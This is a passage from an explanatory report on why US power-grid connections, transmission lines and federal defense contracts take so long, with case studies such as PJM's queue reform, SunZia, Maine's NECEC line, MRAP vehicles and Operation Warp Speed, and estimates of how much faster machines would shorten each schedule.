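The records have large gaps. Rand and colleagues had operating dates for only 72 percent of operating plants and withdrawal dates for about half of withdrawn requests. The column on time after the agreement uses data from 1,161 of 4,432 plants. Texas supplied 55 percent of the plants in the 2024 figure for total waiting time, and the grid operators for New England and much of the Midwest supplied none. Since Texas connects plants faster than most regions, the true national median for 2024 was probably more than 55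 months.

### How much of the wait is study

If 35 of the 55 months come after the agreement, only about 20 come before it, and instant studies would make the whole process at most 1.6 times as fast. This estimate is crude because the two medians cover different samples. The 2025 figures suggest that the time before the agreement is a much larger share of the total, at well over three years out of a little more than five. But the plants that signed agreements in 2025 aren't the same ones that opened that year, so these figures don't establish the share either.

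A typical California solar farm completed since 2018 started operating more than four years after its developer signed a grid connection agreement. Rand and colleagues attribute this delay largely to finding buyers for the power, getting permits and waiting for transmission work. Without a buyer, a developer usually can't get a loan.

In 2025, the grid operator PJM had signed agreements for about 46 gigawatts of projects, but permits, siting disputes and supply chains were holding up many of them, according to its *Generation Interconnection* (2025). Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* reports that more than 50 gigawatts of solar, wind and batteries can now connect, but that it is unclear whether they will be built.

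Very fast machines could remove some of this delay by making transformers and installing solar panels, but they would do less to speed up a county's zoning vote. Utilities also have to switch off lines to connect new equipment, and they prefer to do this in spring or fall, when people use less electricity. A crew that could finish in an hour might get permission even in July, since the line would be off only briefly.

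### Order 2023 and PJM's new process

In July 2023, FERC issued Order 2023, which required operators to study requests in groups, called *clusters*. In the example, the five plants would share the $30 million transformer and pay $6 million each. If A withdrew, the other four would pay $7.5 million each. If three withdrew, the remaining two would fit without the transformer and pay nothing for it. Withdrawals still change what the remaining plants pay, but the engineers can restudy the group once instead of restudying the plants one after another.

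The order also made it expensive to hold a place without a serious project. A company now has to control 90 percent of its site when it applies and all of it by the facilities study. For a 100-megawatt plant, it has to pay a study deposit of $150,000 and put down another $300,000 to show that it is ready. If it withdraws after signing the agreement, it can owe a penalty of 20 percent of its upgrade costs, which would be nearly $5 million for the Ohio farm if upgrades make up the whole $24 million. Operators also face penalties for late studies, but only $1,000 to $2,500 per working day.

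PJM started a similar reform slightly earlier. It stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and spent the next few years working through the old ones. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026) reports that PJM's active queue fell from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 gigawatts in June 2026.

That drop overstates PJM's progress, because a closed queue shrinks even if nobody works faster. In May 2026 PJM also removed 353 old requests whose owners hadn't reapplied under the new rules. The queue is already growing again. PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026) reports that 811 projects applied to the first regular cycle and PJM accepted 715. When studies began on 28 September, 617 remained, with a combined capacity of nearly 169 gigawatts. The other 98 accepted projects left before engineers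 had studied them, so they forced no restudies.

PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) provides the best evidence on speed, with average study times for two earlier groups of old requests.

| | First transition group | Second transition group |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in phase 1 | 306 | 450 |
| Phase 1 impact study | 120 days | 117 days |
| Projects in phase 2 | 216 | 270 |
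| Phase 2 impact study | 183 days | 185 days |
| Projects in phase 3 | 130 | – |
| Phase 3 impact study | 152 days | – |

The first group took about 23 months from the start of phase 1 in January 2024 to the agreements in December 2025. Its three impact studies add up to 455 days, or 15 months. The other 8 months went to steps such as the final contracts and the decision periods in which companies choose whether to stay. The 23 months don't include the time the projects had already spent in the old queue.

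More than half of the first group withdrew before phase 3, so the stricter rules didn't prevent withdrawals. But only 7 projects withdrew in the six months after the agreements. Nationally, 36 percent of the agreements that companies signed from 2000 to 2021 had ended in withdrawal by 2024, though those companies had much longer to withdraw.

It is too early to say that Order 2023 has made connections faster. *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the industry group Advanced Energy United found progress on reform but no evidence yet of quicker processing. Interconnection.fyi is more optimistic because projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 in 2024. The order was meant to produce early withdrawals, but Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the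 Latest LBNL Queued Up Data* also links the large withdrawals of late 2025 to changes in tax law. A plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years had joined the queue in about 2021, before the order was issued, so the order can't explain much of the drop in total waiting time.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, generally connects a plant without requiring upgrades to the wider grid, and tells it to produce less when lines are full. Since 2010, requests to connect there have taken an average of 23 months to reach an agreement. Plants elsewhere can ask for a similar service without guaranteed delivery, but their requests took 35 months, about as long as those for full service. So accepting less reliable delivery doesn't explain the whole difference, and other regions might reach agreements a year sooner by copying more of ERCOT's process.

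### What software has saved so far

PJM is working with Google and its sister company Tapestry on AI tools for connection studies, but has not published any measured savings from them. SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, is working with Hitachi toward a goal of cutting study time by 80 percent.

In a trial at MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, software from Pearl Street reproduced in 10 days a first-phase study that had originally taken nearly two years. The software automates the grid calculations and the search for upgrades. The comparison probably overstates the time saved by the software, because the original two years included waiting and corrections to the data, and the software started with those problems already solved.

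PJM made a more modest gain in real operations. It studied 47 percent more projects in phase 1 of its second group than in phase 1 of its first, in almost the same number of days. It had hired many more staff and automated some of its work, so the gain isn't due to software alone. The number of days may also be a poor measure of how fast the engineers could work, because PJM's rules schedule 120 days for phase 1 and 180 for phase 2. To shorten the wait, PJM would have to change the schedule as well as speed up the studies.

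Suppose a plant spends 23 months in PJM's process and then 35 months on construction and everything else after the agreement, for a total of 58 months. Instant studies would remove 15 months and make the whole process about 1.35 times as fast. If everything after the agreement became ten times faster, it would take 3.5 months, and instant studies would then cut the total from 26.5 months to 11.5, making the process more than twice as fast.

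### Data centers and other large consumers

Large consumers of electricity, or *large loads*, have traditionally connected to the grid through a separate process run by their local utility under state rules. That worked when a new factory needed a few megawatts. The grid operator PJM now expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, 30 of them from data centers, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

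Loads of that size also need careful study for technical reasons. On 22 July 2026, a routine grid disturbance led data centers using a total of nearly 3.9 gigawatts to switch to their own generators at once. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes this as the largest such event in PJM's history, with effects across the entire eastern grid.

In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider standard connection rules for loads above 20 megawatts. On 18 June 2026, FERC responded with separate orders to six regional operators. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts and gave PJM 60 days to justify its existing rules or explain how it would fix them. Those rules include how PJM studies large loads, who pays for upgrades and what service it offers to consumers that can cut their electricity use. American Action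 Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates that an ordinary national rule would have taken two to five years.

The orders haven't produced new rules for PJM yet. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan that would have let PJM cut off large loads that didn't bring matching new power plants. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The operators filed new proposals on 16 November, five months after the June orders.

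PJM has proposed studying power plants and large loads together, in a process that would take one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). It asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Studying both together could avoid some upgrades, since a new plant next to a new data center puts less strain on distant lines.

Some of the plan's intended customers object to it. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) argues that the plan would slow connections for both power plants and consumers. The example with five plants shows one way this could happen. If a data center withdrew from a joint study, the bills of power plants and other data centers could change, and the engineers would have more projects to restudy.

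### Ways round the queue

A data center that can reduce its use of the grid for a few hours may be able to connect years earlier. Grid operators plan for the hours of highest demand, so the grid has spare capacity for most of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the US power system could supply 76 gigawatts of new load if that load cut its use by 0.25 percent over the year, equal to about 22 hours at full power. They didn't model limits on individual transmission lines, so the real figure is probably lower.

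Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that FERC has started to let data centers in PJM that share a site with a power plant take interruptible power until the necessary grid upgrades are complete. Normally, they would have to wait for every upgrade. A company that runs batteries or generators during the interruptions may lose little computing time.

Developers can also reuse an old connection. When a coal plant closes, its lines and transformers can often serve a new plant on the same site. In January 2026, FERC (2026) accepted PJM's rules for transferring a closing plant's connection rights to a replacement. PJM also lets a battery share the connection of a plant that doesn't use all of its capacity. Reusing or sharing a connection saves a lot of time, but the number of suitable connections is limited, and some are far from where developers want to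 build.

PJM has also opened an expedited track for up to ten large projects a year. In October 2026 it accepted the first three, totaling more than 2,100 megawatts, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (2026). Even these projects aren't due to start operating until mid-2029.

Generating power on site is the most complete way around the queue. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in Memphis, Tennessee, where it turned a former appliance factory into a data center called Colossus. xAI says the conversion took 122 days. When it began training AI models there in July 2024, the grid could supply only a small part of the power it needed, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers for the rest. The regional power authority approved 150 megawatts that November, and the substation to deliver it was ready in May 2025. The turbines let xAI do about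 ten months of computing that would otherwise have had to wait.

By spring 2025, the site had as many as 35 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, which argued on behalf of residents that the turbines needed an air permit. The county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the data center started work. A company that had waited for the permit would have saved no time by using turbines, because the grid connection arrived two months before the permit did.

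Generating power on site from gas also involves a queue, because manufacturers have sold their large turbines years ahead. A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines in case one breaks down, which makes its power more expensive. Machines that could build turbines quickly would shorten the wait for equipment, but a large gas plant would still need a pipeline and an air permit.

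## High-voltage transmission lines

A wind farm with every permit and a grid connection may still be hundreds of miles from the people who would buy its power. The United States is slow to build the high-voltage transmission lines that cover that distance. An interstate line takes 10 years on average, according to *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026). High-voltage construction was slower in 2021 through 2024 than in any other year since at least 2010.

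### Why a long line needs so many consents

A transmission line needs an unbroken route, so its developer can't just pick another town, as a data center developer can. Suppose a 500-mile line would run from wind farms in state A, across state B, to a city in state C. The company has to acquire land rights from several hundred owners and may need permits from a dozen counties. Each state must give *siting approval*, which settles the route and authorizes construction. If the line crosses federal land, a federal agency has to agree too. One refusal can force a detour, which brings in new landowners and counties that can also refuse.

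If landowners won't sell, *eminent domain* allows a government, or a company it gives this power, to take their land for a public use if it pays compensation. States often grant this power to the builders of lines they approve, but a builder can't use it against a state that refuses approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026), critics object that one state can block a line that its neighbors support.

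State B may have good reason to refuse. States typically consider only their own benefits, according to *Clearing the Path for Power* (2025), a paper from Americans for Clean Energy Grid, which campaigns for more transmission. Suppose the line is worth $300 million a year to state A and $400 million to state C, while state B gets no power from it and bears $20 million a year in damage to farmland, views and property values. A payment to B of slightly more than $20 million a year would leave all three states better off. But B can hold out for far more, since the other two would lose $700 million a year if it refused. If there were three states like B along the route, each could try to claim most of the gain, and the bargaining could take years.

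Interstate gas pipelines avoid much of this, because FERC approves their routes and its approval gives developers the power of eminent domain. King and colleagues report that the median environmental impact statement (EIS) took 15 months for pipelines and 34 months for transmission lines. FERC may not be the only reason for the difference, since the sample is small (35 pipelines and 53 transmission lines) and many of the lines that need an EIS cross large areas of federal land in the West.

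### Nearly two decades for SunZia

The SunZia line runs 550 miles from central New Mexico to Arizona and carries wind power for Arizona and California. It became a leading example in the campaign for the 2026 permitting act. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico began his first public presentation of the bill with SunZia, according to Heatmap's *Why Everyone Loves BAAJA’s Transmission Section* (2026).

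The developers started planning in 2006 and applied to cross federal land in September 2008.

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 – January 2015 | Federal review, including a dispute with the military | 6 years 4 months |
| January 2015 – September 2018 | Arizona approved the line and New Mexico refused it | 3 years 8 months |
| September 2018 – May 2023 | Rerouting, new state approvals and another federal review | 4 years 8 months |
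| September 2023 – 2026 | Construction, with financing and a lawsuit at the same time | About 2.5 years |

The Bureau of Land Management finished its EIS in June 2013 but didn't approve the line for another 19 months. The Defense Department feared that the wires would interfere with missile tests near the White Sands range in New Mexico. The developers eventually agreed to bury about five miles of the line, in three places.

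Arizona approved the line in February 2016. New Mexico's utility commission rejected the application in September 2018, partly because it lacked detail about the line's exact route. The developers proposed a new route farther from the missile tests. Both states then had to approve the changes, and the Bureau of Land Management spent nearly two more years on a new review.

Pattern Energy, which had bought the project in 2022, began construction in September 2023 and completed $11 billion of financing for the line and its wind farm that December. In January 2024, two tribes and two conservation groups sued, arguing that the government had not properly consulted the tribes about the San Pedro Valley, which they consider a cultural landscape. A judge refused to halt the work. An appeals court revived the suit in May 2025, but Pattern had already built much of the line by then, so the suit did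 little to delay SunZia or protect the valley.

Construction took about a seventh of the time from the federal application to full operation. If machines had built the line ten times faster, it would have opened a little over two years earlier. Knowing in 2009 which route the military and New Mexico would accept might have saved more time, because the developers could have avoided most of the 4 years and 8 months after the refusal. But the line might not have opened that much sooner, because the developers also needed customers for the power, and lenders might not have financed it in 2015.

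### A vote in Maine and a buried cable in Germany

The New England Clean Energy Connect carries Canadian hydropower 145 miles through Maine, mainly for customers in Massachusetts. Massachusetts first chose a different line, through New Hampshire, but a New Hampshire state committee unanimously rejected it a week later, in February 2018.

Maine's regulators approved the replacement, and construction began in January 2021. That November, 59 percent of Maine's voters backed a law to ban it, and work stopped within weeks. Maine's highest court later ruled that the ban could not apply if the company had done substantial construction in good faith before the vote, and a jury found that it had. Work resumed in August 2023, and the line opened in January 2026.

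The company had planned roughly two years of construction. Machines ten times as fast would have finished in about ten weeks, long before the vote. Opponents who expected this would have to fight harder before approval, so fast construction might only move part of the dispute earlier.

Germany's SuedLink cable will carry wind power about 430 miles from the north coast to Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg. Parliament declared the line necessary in 2013, and the grid operators planned to use overhead wires and open it in 2022. Residents protested against the pylons, and Bavaria's government took their side. In 2015, parliament gave underground cables priority for lines of this kind, and the operators had to plan the route again. Construction began in September 2023, and the operators then hoped to finish by the end of 2028.

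SuedLink took ten years to reach construction even though a single federal regulator approves its route. Giving one body authority over the decision doesn't remove the opposition. Germany has since simplified its procedures, and King and colleagues report that the regulator approved 45 percent more kilometers of high-voltage line in 2025 than in 2024. The increase is encouraging, but it could come from a few large projects reaching approval in the same year.

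Burying the SuedLink cable removed the main objection to the project, at a cost of several billion euros, but farmers then objected that the cables would warm and dry their soil. Very capable machines could make digging much cheaper, so developers could afford to bury more lines. That might also shorten approvals, provided developers proposed burial from the start.

### Federal approval when a state won't decide

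In 2005, Congress tried to deal with state vetoes by giving FERC *backstop siting authority*, the power to approve some lines that a state has not approved. Kelinsky (2023), in *Transmission*, describes the intended case as a line from state A to state C that state B might otherwise block.

Before FERC could use the power, the Department of Energy had to consult the affected states and designate a *national interest electric transmission corridor*, an area where the grid was short of capacity. FERC could then permit a line in that corridor if the state had "withheld approval for more than one year."

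Two court rulings disabled the arrangement. In 2009, a federal appeals court held that a state had not "withheld approval" if it rejected a project, so FERC could act only when a state failed to decide. A state could therefore still block a line by rejecting it promptly. In 2011, another appeals court canceled the department's first two corridors because the department had not adequately consulted the states.

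Congress amended the backstop siting law in 2021 so that FERC could also consider lines that states had denied. FERC can use this power only in corridors that the Department of Energy has designated. The department listed ten possible corridors in May 2024 and cut the list to three that December. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department had not made a final decision on any of them as of 27 April 2026. By then, FERC had not approved any lines under the backstop siting power, which Congress had created more than two decades earlier.

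### What the 2026 permitting act does for transmission

The bill as introduced abolished the national corridors and let FERC permit lines in the public interest, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*. Abolishing the corridors would remove the step at which the old system repeatedly failed. Under the version Congress passed, developers can go to FERC if a state has neither approved nor denied their line after a year, according to St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*.

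A developer who expects the state to do nothing must still wait the full year. A company that needs approval from five states can apply to all of them on the same day and wait out the year once. Under rules that FERC adopted in 2024, the federal process starts only after the state has had its full year. If FERC then needed 15 months, the median for a pipeline's EIS, the developer would wait 27 months in all. At the median for transmission lines, the total would be 46 months.

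FERC might also take longer because the act gives it so much other work. In *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, McCarthy (2026) says the main question is the order in which FERC will tackle its new workload. A developer who leaves a state's queue could then have to wait in FERC's.

Backstop siting can save time even if developers seldom use it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the 2021 version might encourage states and developers to agree in order to avoid the federal process. In the example with three states, B could demand a large share of the $700 million a year without backstop siting because it could block the line forever. If B can only delay the line by two or three years, the others have less reason to pay that much, and B might settle for a payment closer to its actual losses.

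FERC's approval would not have shortened SunZia's first six years, which went to a review by a different federal agency and a dispute with the military. At best, it would have shortened the period after New Mexico's refusal.

A line that FERC has approved still has to cross private land. Even before the 2026 act, the Federal Power Act let the holder of a backstop permit use eminent domain. Since 2021, the holder has first had to make good-faith efforts to engage with landowners. Landowners can contest the price, but they can't hold out indefinitely.

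The states and utilities also have to agree on who pays. Since 2011, FERC has required that each group of customers pay roughly in proportion to its benefits, and that customers who gain nothing pay nothing. Planners usually count benefits that are easy to measure, such as cheaper electricity. They find it harder to estimate the value of preventing a blackout during a rare winter storm, and customers who expect a small benefit have good reason to dispute a large estimate.

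As introduced, the BAAJA permitting bill set up a federal framework for dividing the costs of transmission lines and required planning between regions (Lala, 2026, *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*). Representative Josh Harder of California called cost sharing "by far probably the most important part" of the bill (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*). In 2011, FERC had already told neighboring regions to coordinate their plans, but developers have built few lines between regions since.

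Regions differ greatly in how much they need such lines. In 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, found that 35 gigawatts of additional transfer capacity between regions would improve reliability. Links between Texas and its neighbors accounted for 14 of the 35. Thirteen of the 23 US regions in the study needed none, so their customers may be reluctant to pay for new lines unless they get cheaper power.

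### What the projections assume

Several groups have used computer models of the power system to project the act's effects. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* analyzes the bill as introduced and is among the most optimistic, projecting savings of more than $350 billion through 2050. King and colleagues also modeled the introduced bill, including its pipeline provisions and its rule that data centers pay their own infrastructure costs.

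The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, opposed the bill but supported its transmission provisions. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) gives one favorable and one unfavorable scenario.

| Analysis | Effect on transmission | Effect on greenhouse gas emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future | Total capacity 30% higher by 2041, and capacity between regions more than doubled | Power sector emits 1.8 billion fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide in total through 2041 |
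| King and colleagues | Lines between regions built at nearly three times the recent rate | Whole economy emits 5–148 million tonnes less in 2040 |
| NRDC, low emissions | New lines between regions allowed from 2032 instead of 2038 | Power sector emits 54 million tonnes less in 2038 |
| NRDC, high emissions | Same as above | Power sector emits 30 million tonnes more in 2038 |

NRDC criticizes the other models for crediting the act with all the benefits of regional planning, which FERC had already ordered in 2024 in Order 1920, and for assuming that the Trump administration will stop obstructing wind and solar permits. Both criticisms are reasonable, the second because a faster procedure doesn't help a developer if officials are determined to refuse.

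NRDC's unfavorable scenario combines the act with cheaper gas, higher demand from data centers and continued obstruction of renewable permits. NRDC didn't run the same assumptions without the act, and it acknowledges that the act may not be responsible for all of them. The extra 30 million tonnes are therefore a bound on what might happen and can't be attributed to the act alone.

These models calculate which plants and lines would be cheapest, given limits on what developers can build and when. They don't estimate how much time the act will save. NRDC assumed the six-year difference between 2038 and 2032. Rhodium's companion study, *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026), likewise represents the act partly as faster and cheaper construction of lines. It finds that the transmission provisions alone would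 lower household electricity bills by 1 to 2 percent in 2035. If FERC were slow, or states found new ways to resist, the lines and the savings would arrive later.

### New wires on existing routes

A utility can avoid most of these consents by *reconductoring*, or replacing the wires on an existing line. It already has the land rights and the towers, and the neighbors are used to the line. The 2026 act also exempts such projects from NEPA review, as St. John reports.

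Ordinary wires have a steel core and sag as they heat up, so operators limit the current to keep them a safe distance above trees and roads. Newer wires have a light core of carbon fiber or another composite. They sag much less and can often carry about twice the current on the same towers. A 2024 study by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab found that using them widely could quadruple the pace at which the US grid adds capacity by 2035. NRDC assumes a much smaller contribution in its model, with advanced transmission technologies raising the capacity of existing lines by 10 percent by 2032.

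The gain depends heavily on a line's length. Heat usually limits lines shorter than about 50 miles, so better wires help them most. Longer lines that carry alternating current, as most do, reach a different limit first. The power that such a line can carry is roughly

P = V² sin δ / X

Here *V* is the voltage, *δ* measures how far the electrical cycle at one end lags behind the cycle at the other, and *X* is the line's reactance, its opposition to changes in current. Operators have to keep *δ* well below 90 degrees, or the two ends can fall out of step and cause a blackout. Reactance grows with length, so a line twice as long can carry about half as much power. A typical 345-kilovolt line can carry around 1,200 megawatts over 50 miles but only about 400 over 300 miles. Replacing the wires hardly changes the reactance, so wires that tolerate more heat would add very little capacity to the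 longer line.

Utilities can raise the limit by adding equipment that offsets some of the reactance, or by raising the voltage. Doubling the voltage would quadruple the capacity, but it usually requires taller towers and a wider strip of land, so the utility needs many of the consents it hoped to avoid. Rewiring also can't bring power from a windy area that has no large line.

Even if new wires would double a line's capacity, the utility may have to replace transformers at both ends and strengthen old towers. It also has to take the line out of service for much of the work, unless its crews can work on live wires. Faster machines would help more with rewiring than with a new interstate route, because physical work takes up more of the schedule. If rewiring a 40-mile line took 6 months of approvals and 18 months of work, machines ten times faster would cut the total from 24 months to about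 8. The same machines would have shortened SunZia's schedule by only about an eighth.

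## Government contracting and its fast tracks

A private utility that decides to rewire a power line can hire a builder the same week. A federal agency first needs money from Congress and then usually has to hold a competition among suppliers. Much of the evidence on how long this takes comes from the Department of Defense, the largest federal buyer.

### From a stated need to a signed contract

Suppose an Army command decides in January 2027 that it needs a $300 million radar network. Its staff write the *requirement*, which describes what the radars must do, and senior officials approve it. By then the command has missed the budget request that the president sends to Congress in early 2027, so the radars go into the February 2028 request, which covers the fiscal year that starts on 1 October 2028. Congress must also pass an *appropriation*, the law that lets the Army spend the money. Even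 if Congress passes it on time, the Army will have waited 21 months for the money.

Congress has finished all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the mid-1970s. When the bills are late, temporary funding laws keep agencies running but generally bar new programs. Sometimes Congress doesn't pass those laws either, and agencies close. Many agencies closed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and parts of the government closed again from 14 February to 30 April 2026, according to the fiscal year 2026 report on contract disputes by GAO, Congress's auditor.

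To choose a supplier, the Army issues a *solicitation*, which describes what the Army wants to buy and how it will judge offers. Specialists evaluate the proposals and prices, and the Army may negotiate with the bidders. Finally, a *contracting officer*, who has written authority to commit the government's money, signs the contract.

The time from solicitation to signature is the *award lead time*. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) gives the medians for fiscal years 2019 to 2022.

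| Value | New stand-alone contract | Order under an existing contract |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to $10 million | 90 days | 18 days |
| $10 million to $50 million | 132 days | 76 days |
| $50 million to $250 million | 213 days | 134 days |
| $250 million or more | 322 days | 129 days |

Over those four years, the median award time for all awards above $250,000 fell from 41 days to 32. For awards of $50 million or more, it rose from 185 to 255. Small orders dominate the overall median, but most of the money goes to larger purchases. Size explains only part of the variation. For stand-alone contracts of $250 million or more, the Army's median was 200 days and the Navy's was 342. HSToday reported that award times in an earlier GAO sample of 129 weapons contracts ranged from less than a month to more than four years.

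These figures leave out everything before the solicitation. The department built a system to track 12 steps in its largest purchases, including four that come before the solicitation, but GAO found that the data had too many gaps to be of much use.

The Army can start the competition before it has the appropriation. If it issued the radar solicitation in mid-November 2027 and took the median 322 days, it could sign on 1 October 2028, the first day it could have the money. Software that evaluated proposals instantly would let the Army start the competition later, but the radars wouldn't arrive any sooner. Award lead time delays a purchase when the money is already available, or when officials wait until they are sure of getting the money before they start a competition.

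### Protests by losing bidders

A company that loses can file a *bid protest* with GAO, arguing that the agency broke the rules of the competition. GAO has 100 days to decide. If the company protests promptly, generally within 10 days of the award or 5 days of a required *debriefing* (the agency's explanation of why the company lost), the agency must halt work on the contract until GAO rules. A senior official can override this automatic stay for urgent reasons.

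In fiscal year 2025, companies filed 1,688 cases, 6 percent fewer than the year before, according to GAO (2025). GAO ruled on the merits of 380 and upheld 53 (14 percent). But protesters got some kind of relief in 52 percent of cases, because agencies often correct a mistake before GAO rules. GAO met the 100-day limit in every case that year and in fiscal 2026, although the shutdown in the fall of 2025 extended the deadlines of 249 open cases by up to 43 days.

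Most purchases never draw a protest. The Department of Defense made about 57,000 awards above $250,000 in fiscal 2022, while all federal agencies drew 1,658 cases. Bleicher, Broder and colleagues (2025) report in *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* that filings have fallen by 39 percent since 2016. The decline may have causes other than agencies making fewer mistakes. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the latest fall to a drop in the number of contracts, and some companies may instead be going to the Court of Federal Claims, which has no 100-day limit.

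A dispute over military satellite terminals shows how much the stay matters. The Air Force told bidders that their terminals had to be certified when they submitted their proposals. ATP Gov offered certified terminals for about $300 million, but the Air Force chose iGov's $180 million offer, even though iGov's version still needed certification. GAO upheld ATP's protest in December 2024, partly because ATP would have offered a different and more capable terminal if it had known that certification could come later. But ATP had protested more than five days after its debriefing, which was too late to trigger a stay, so iGov had kept working. The Air Force refused to reopen the award because of the cost and delay.

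As with lawsuits over permits, a fast enough supplier could finish before the ruling unless it had to stop work.

### The legal shortcuts

Federal law offers several ways to buy faster.

| Shortcut | When an agency can use it | What it avoids | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency exception | Delay would seriously harm the government | Full competition | The agency must still ask as many companies as practicable, and the contract normally lasts no more than a year |
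| Letter contract | Work has to start before the two sides can settle the terms | Waiting for a final price | Defense agencies can generally commit only half the maximum price before settling, or three quarters once they have a full proposal |
| Other transaction agreement | Mainly research, prototypes and production that follows a successful prototype | Many federal contracting rules | Prototype deals usually need a small or nontraditional supplier, or a company that shares the cost |
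| Priority order under the Defense Production Act | The government finds the order necessary for national defense | The supplier's queue | It can't supply capacity that doesn't exist, and most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them |

Poor planning doesn't count as urgency. An agency that forgot to renew a contract can't legally use the exception to skip the competition, though officials about to lose a vital service are sometimes tempted to.

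Letter contracts save time at the start but weaken the government's bargaining position. The company is already working and recovering its costs, so it has less reason to hurry the price talks. It can also spend heavily and then cite those costs as evidence of what the job requires.

A priority order, a tool with roots in the Second World War, moves the government ahead of other customers. If a steel mill is full, another customer has to wait longer, so the Defense Production Act also lets the government pay to expand production. Between March and September 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act*, agencies used these powers or similar ones in 43 contracts and agreements for medical supplies, initially worth about $3.9 billion.

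All of these shortcuts still require an appropriation. An official who commits money that Congress hasn't provided breaks the Antideficiency Act and can be fired or, for a willful violation, sent to prison.

### Armored vehicles for Iraq

In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect explosions from below. The Marine Corps sent Humvees with extra armor instead, and the Pentagon's inspector general later found that officials had stopped processing the request. In November 2006, the military set up a joint office to buy mine-resistant vehicles, according to the Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*.

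On 2 May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the department to treat the vehicles as its highest-priority purchase, in a memo quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2008). By early June he had also approved a DX rating, the top priority level for materials such as armor steel. Manufacturers had delivered 9,121 vehicles by May 2008 and had built 16,204 by July 2009, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). Production funding was about $22.7 billion, or $1.4 million per vehicle. Most of it came from supplemental appropriations, which Congress passes outside the annual budget cycle.

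GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes how the military kept its requirements to a minimum, chose designs close to ones already on the market, and signed contracts with nine suppliers. The military built, tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time. By July 2008, when the tests were nearly complete, the Marine Corps had already ordered 14,173 vehicles. Some suppliers bought steel with their own money before they had an order.

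GAO judged the results very good overall. But 27 months passed between the commanders' request and Gates's memo, and another 12 between the memo and the delivery of the 9,121st vehicle. If factories had been ten times faster, the total would have fallen only from 39 months to about 28. An earlier decision by someone with Gates's authority could have saved about two years.

The hurry also left little time to compare alternatives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later studied Army units' casualty records and found that these vehicles saved no more lives than medium-armored ones costing about a third as much. The Pentagon rejected that conclusion and credited the heavier vehicles with saving thousands of lives. The units that got them may have faced greater danger, which makes the comparison difficult.

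### Vaccines bought before anyone knew they worked

In 2020, the US government bought COVID-19 vaccines while companies were still testing them. Congress had provided emergency money that March. On 22 July, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, and on 11 August it agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for the same number. By November it had production agreements for six vaccines, according to GAO's 2021 review of the vaccine contracts.

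Pfizer's large trial began on 27 July. Regulators authorized its vaccine on 11 December, and trucks left the factory two days later because Pfizer had already made millions of doses. Contracting added almost nothing to the schedule, since the government had signed before the trial started. Most of the remaining wait was for evidence. Enough volunteers had to catch the virus to show whether the vaccine worked, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose.

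The agreements divided the risk differently. Pfizer would be paid only for doses delivered after authorization, so it bore the loss if its vaccine failed. The government paid much of Moderna's development cost as well as ordering doses. It backed six vaccines in all, and GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes the use of several vaccine technologies as a way to reduce risk. If each of the six had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 98 percent. If all six had used the same technology, they might have failed together. Regulators had authorized three of the six by the end of February 2021.

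| | Armored vehicles | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or simplified | Detailed requirements | Many contracting rules, through other transaction agreements |
| Overlapped | Production, testing and fielding | Some trial phases with each other, and manufacturing with trials |
| Paid for at risk | Steel bought before orders, and vehicles ordered before tests ended | Factories and doses for vaccines that might fail |

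Both purchases had a clear goal, a lot of money and strong political support. Many ordinary purchases have none of these, so copying the contract terms alone probably wouldn't make them as fast.

### What faster buying costs

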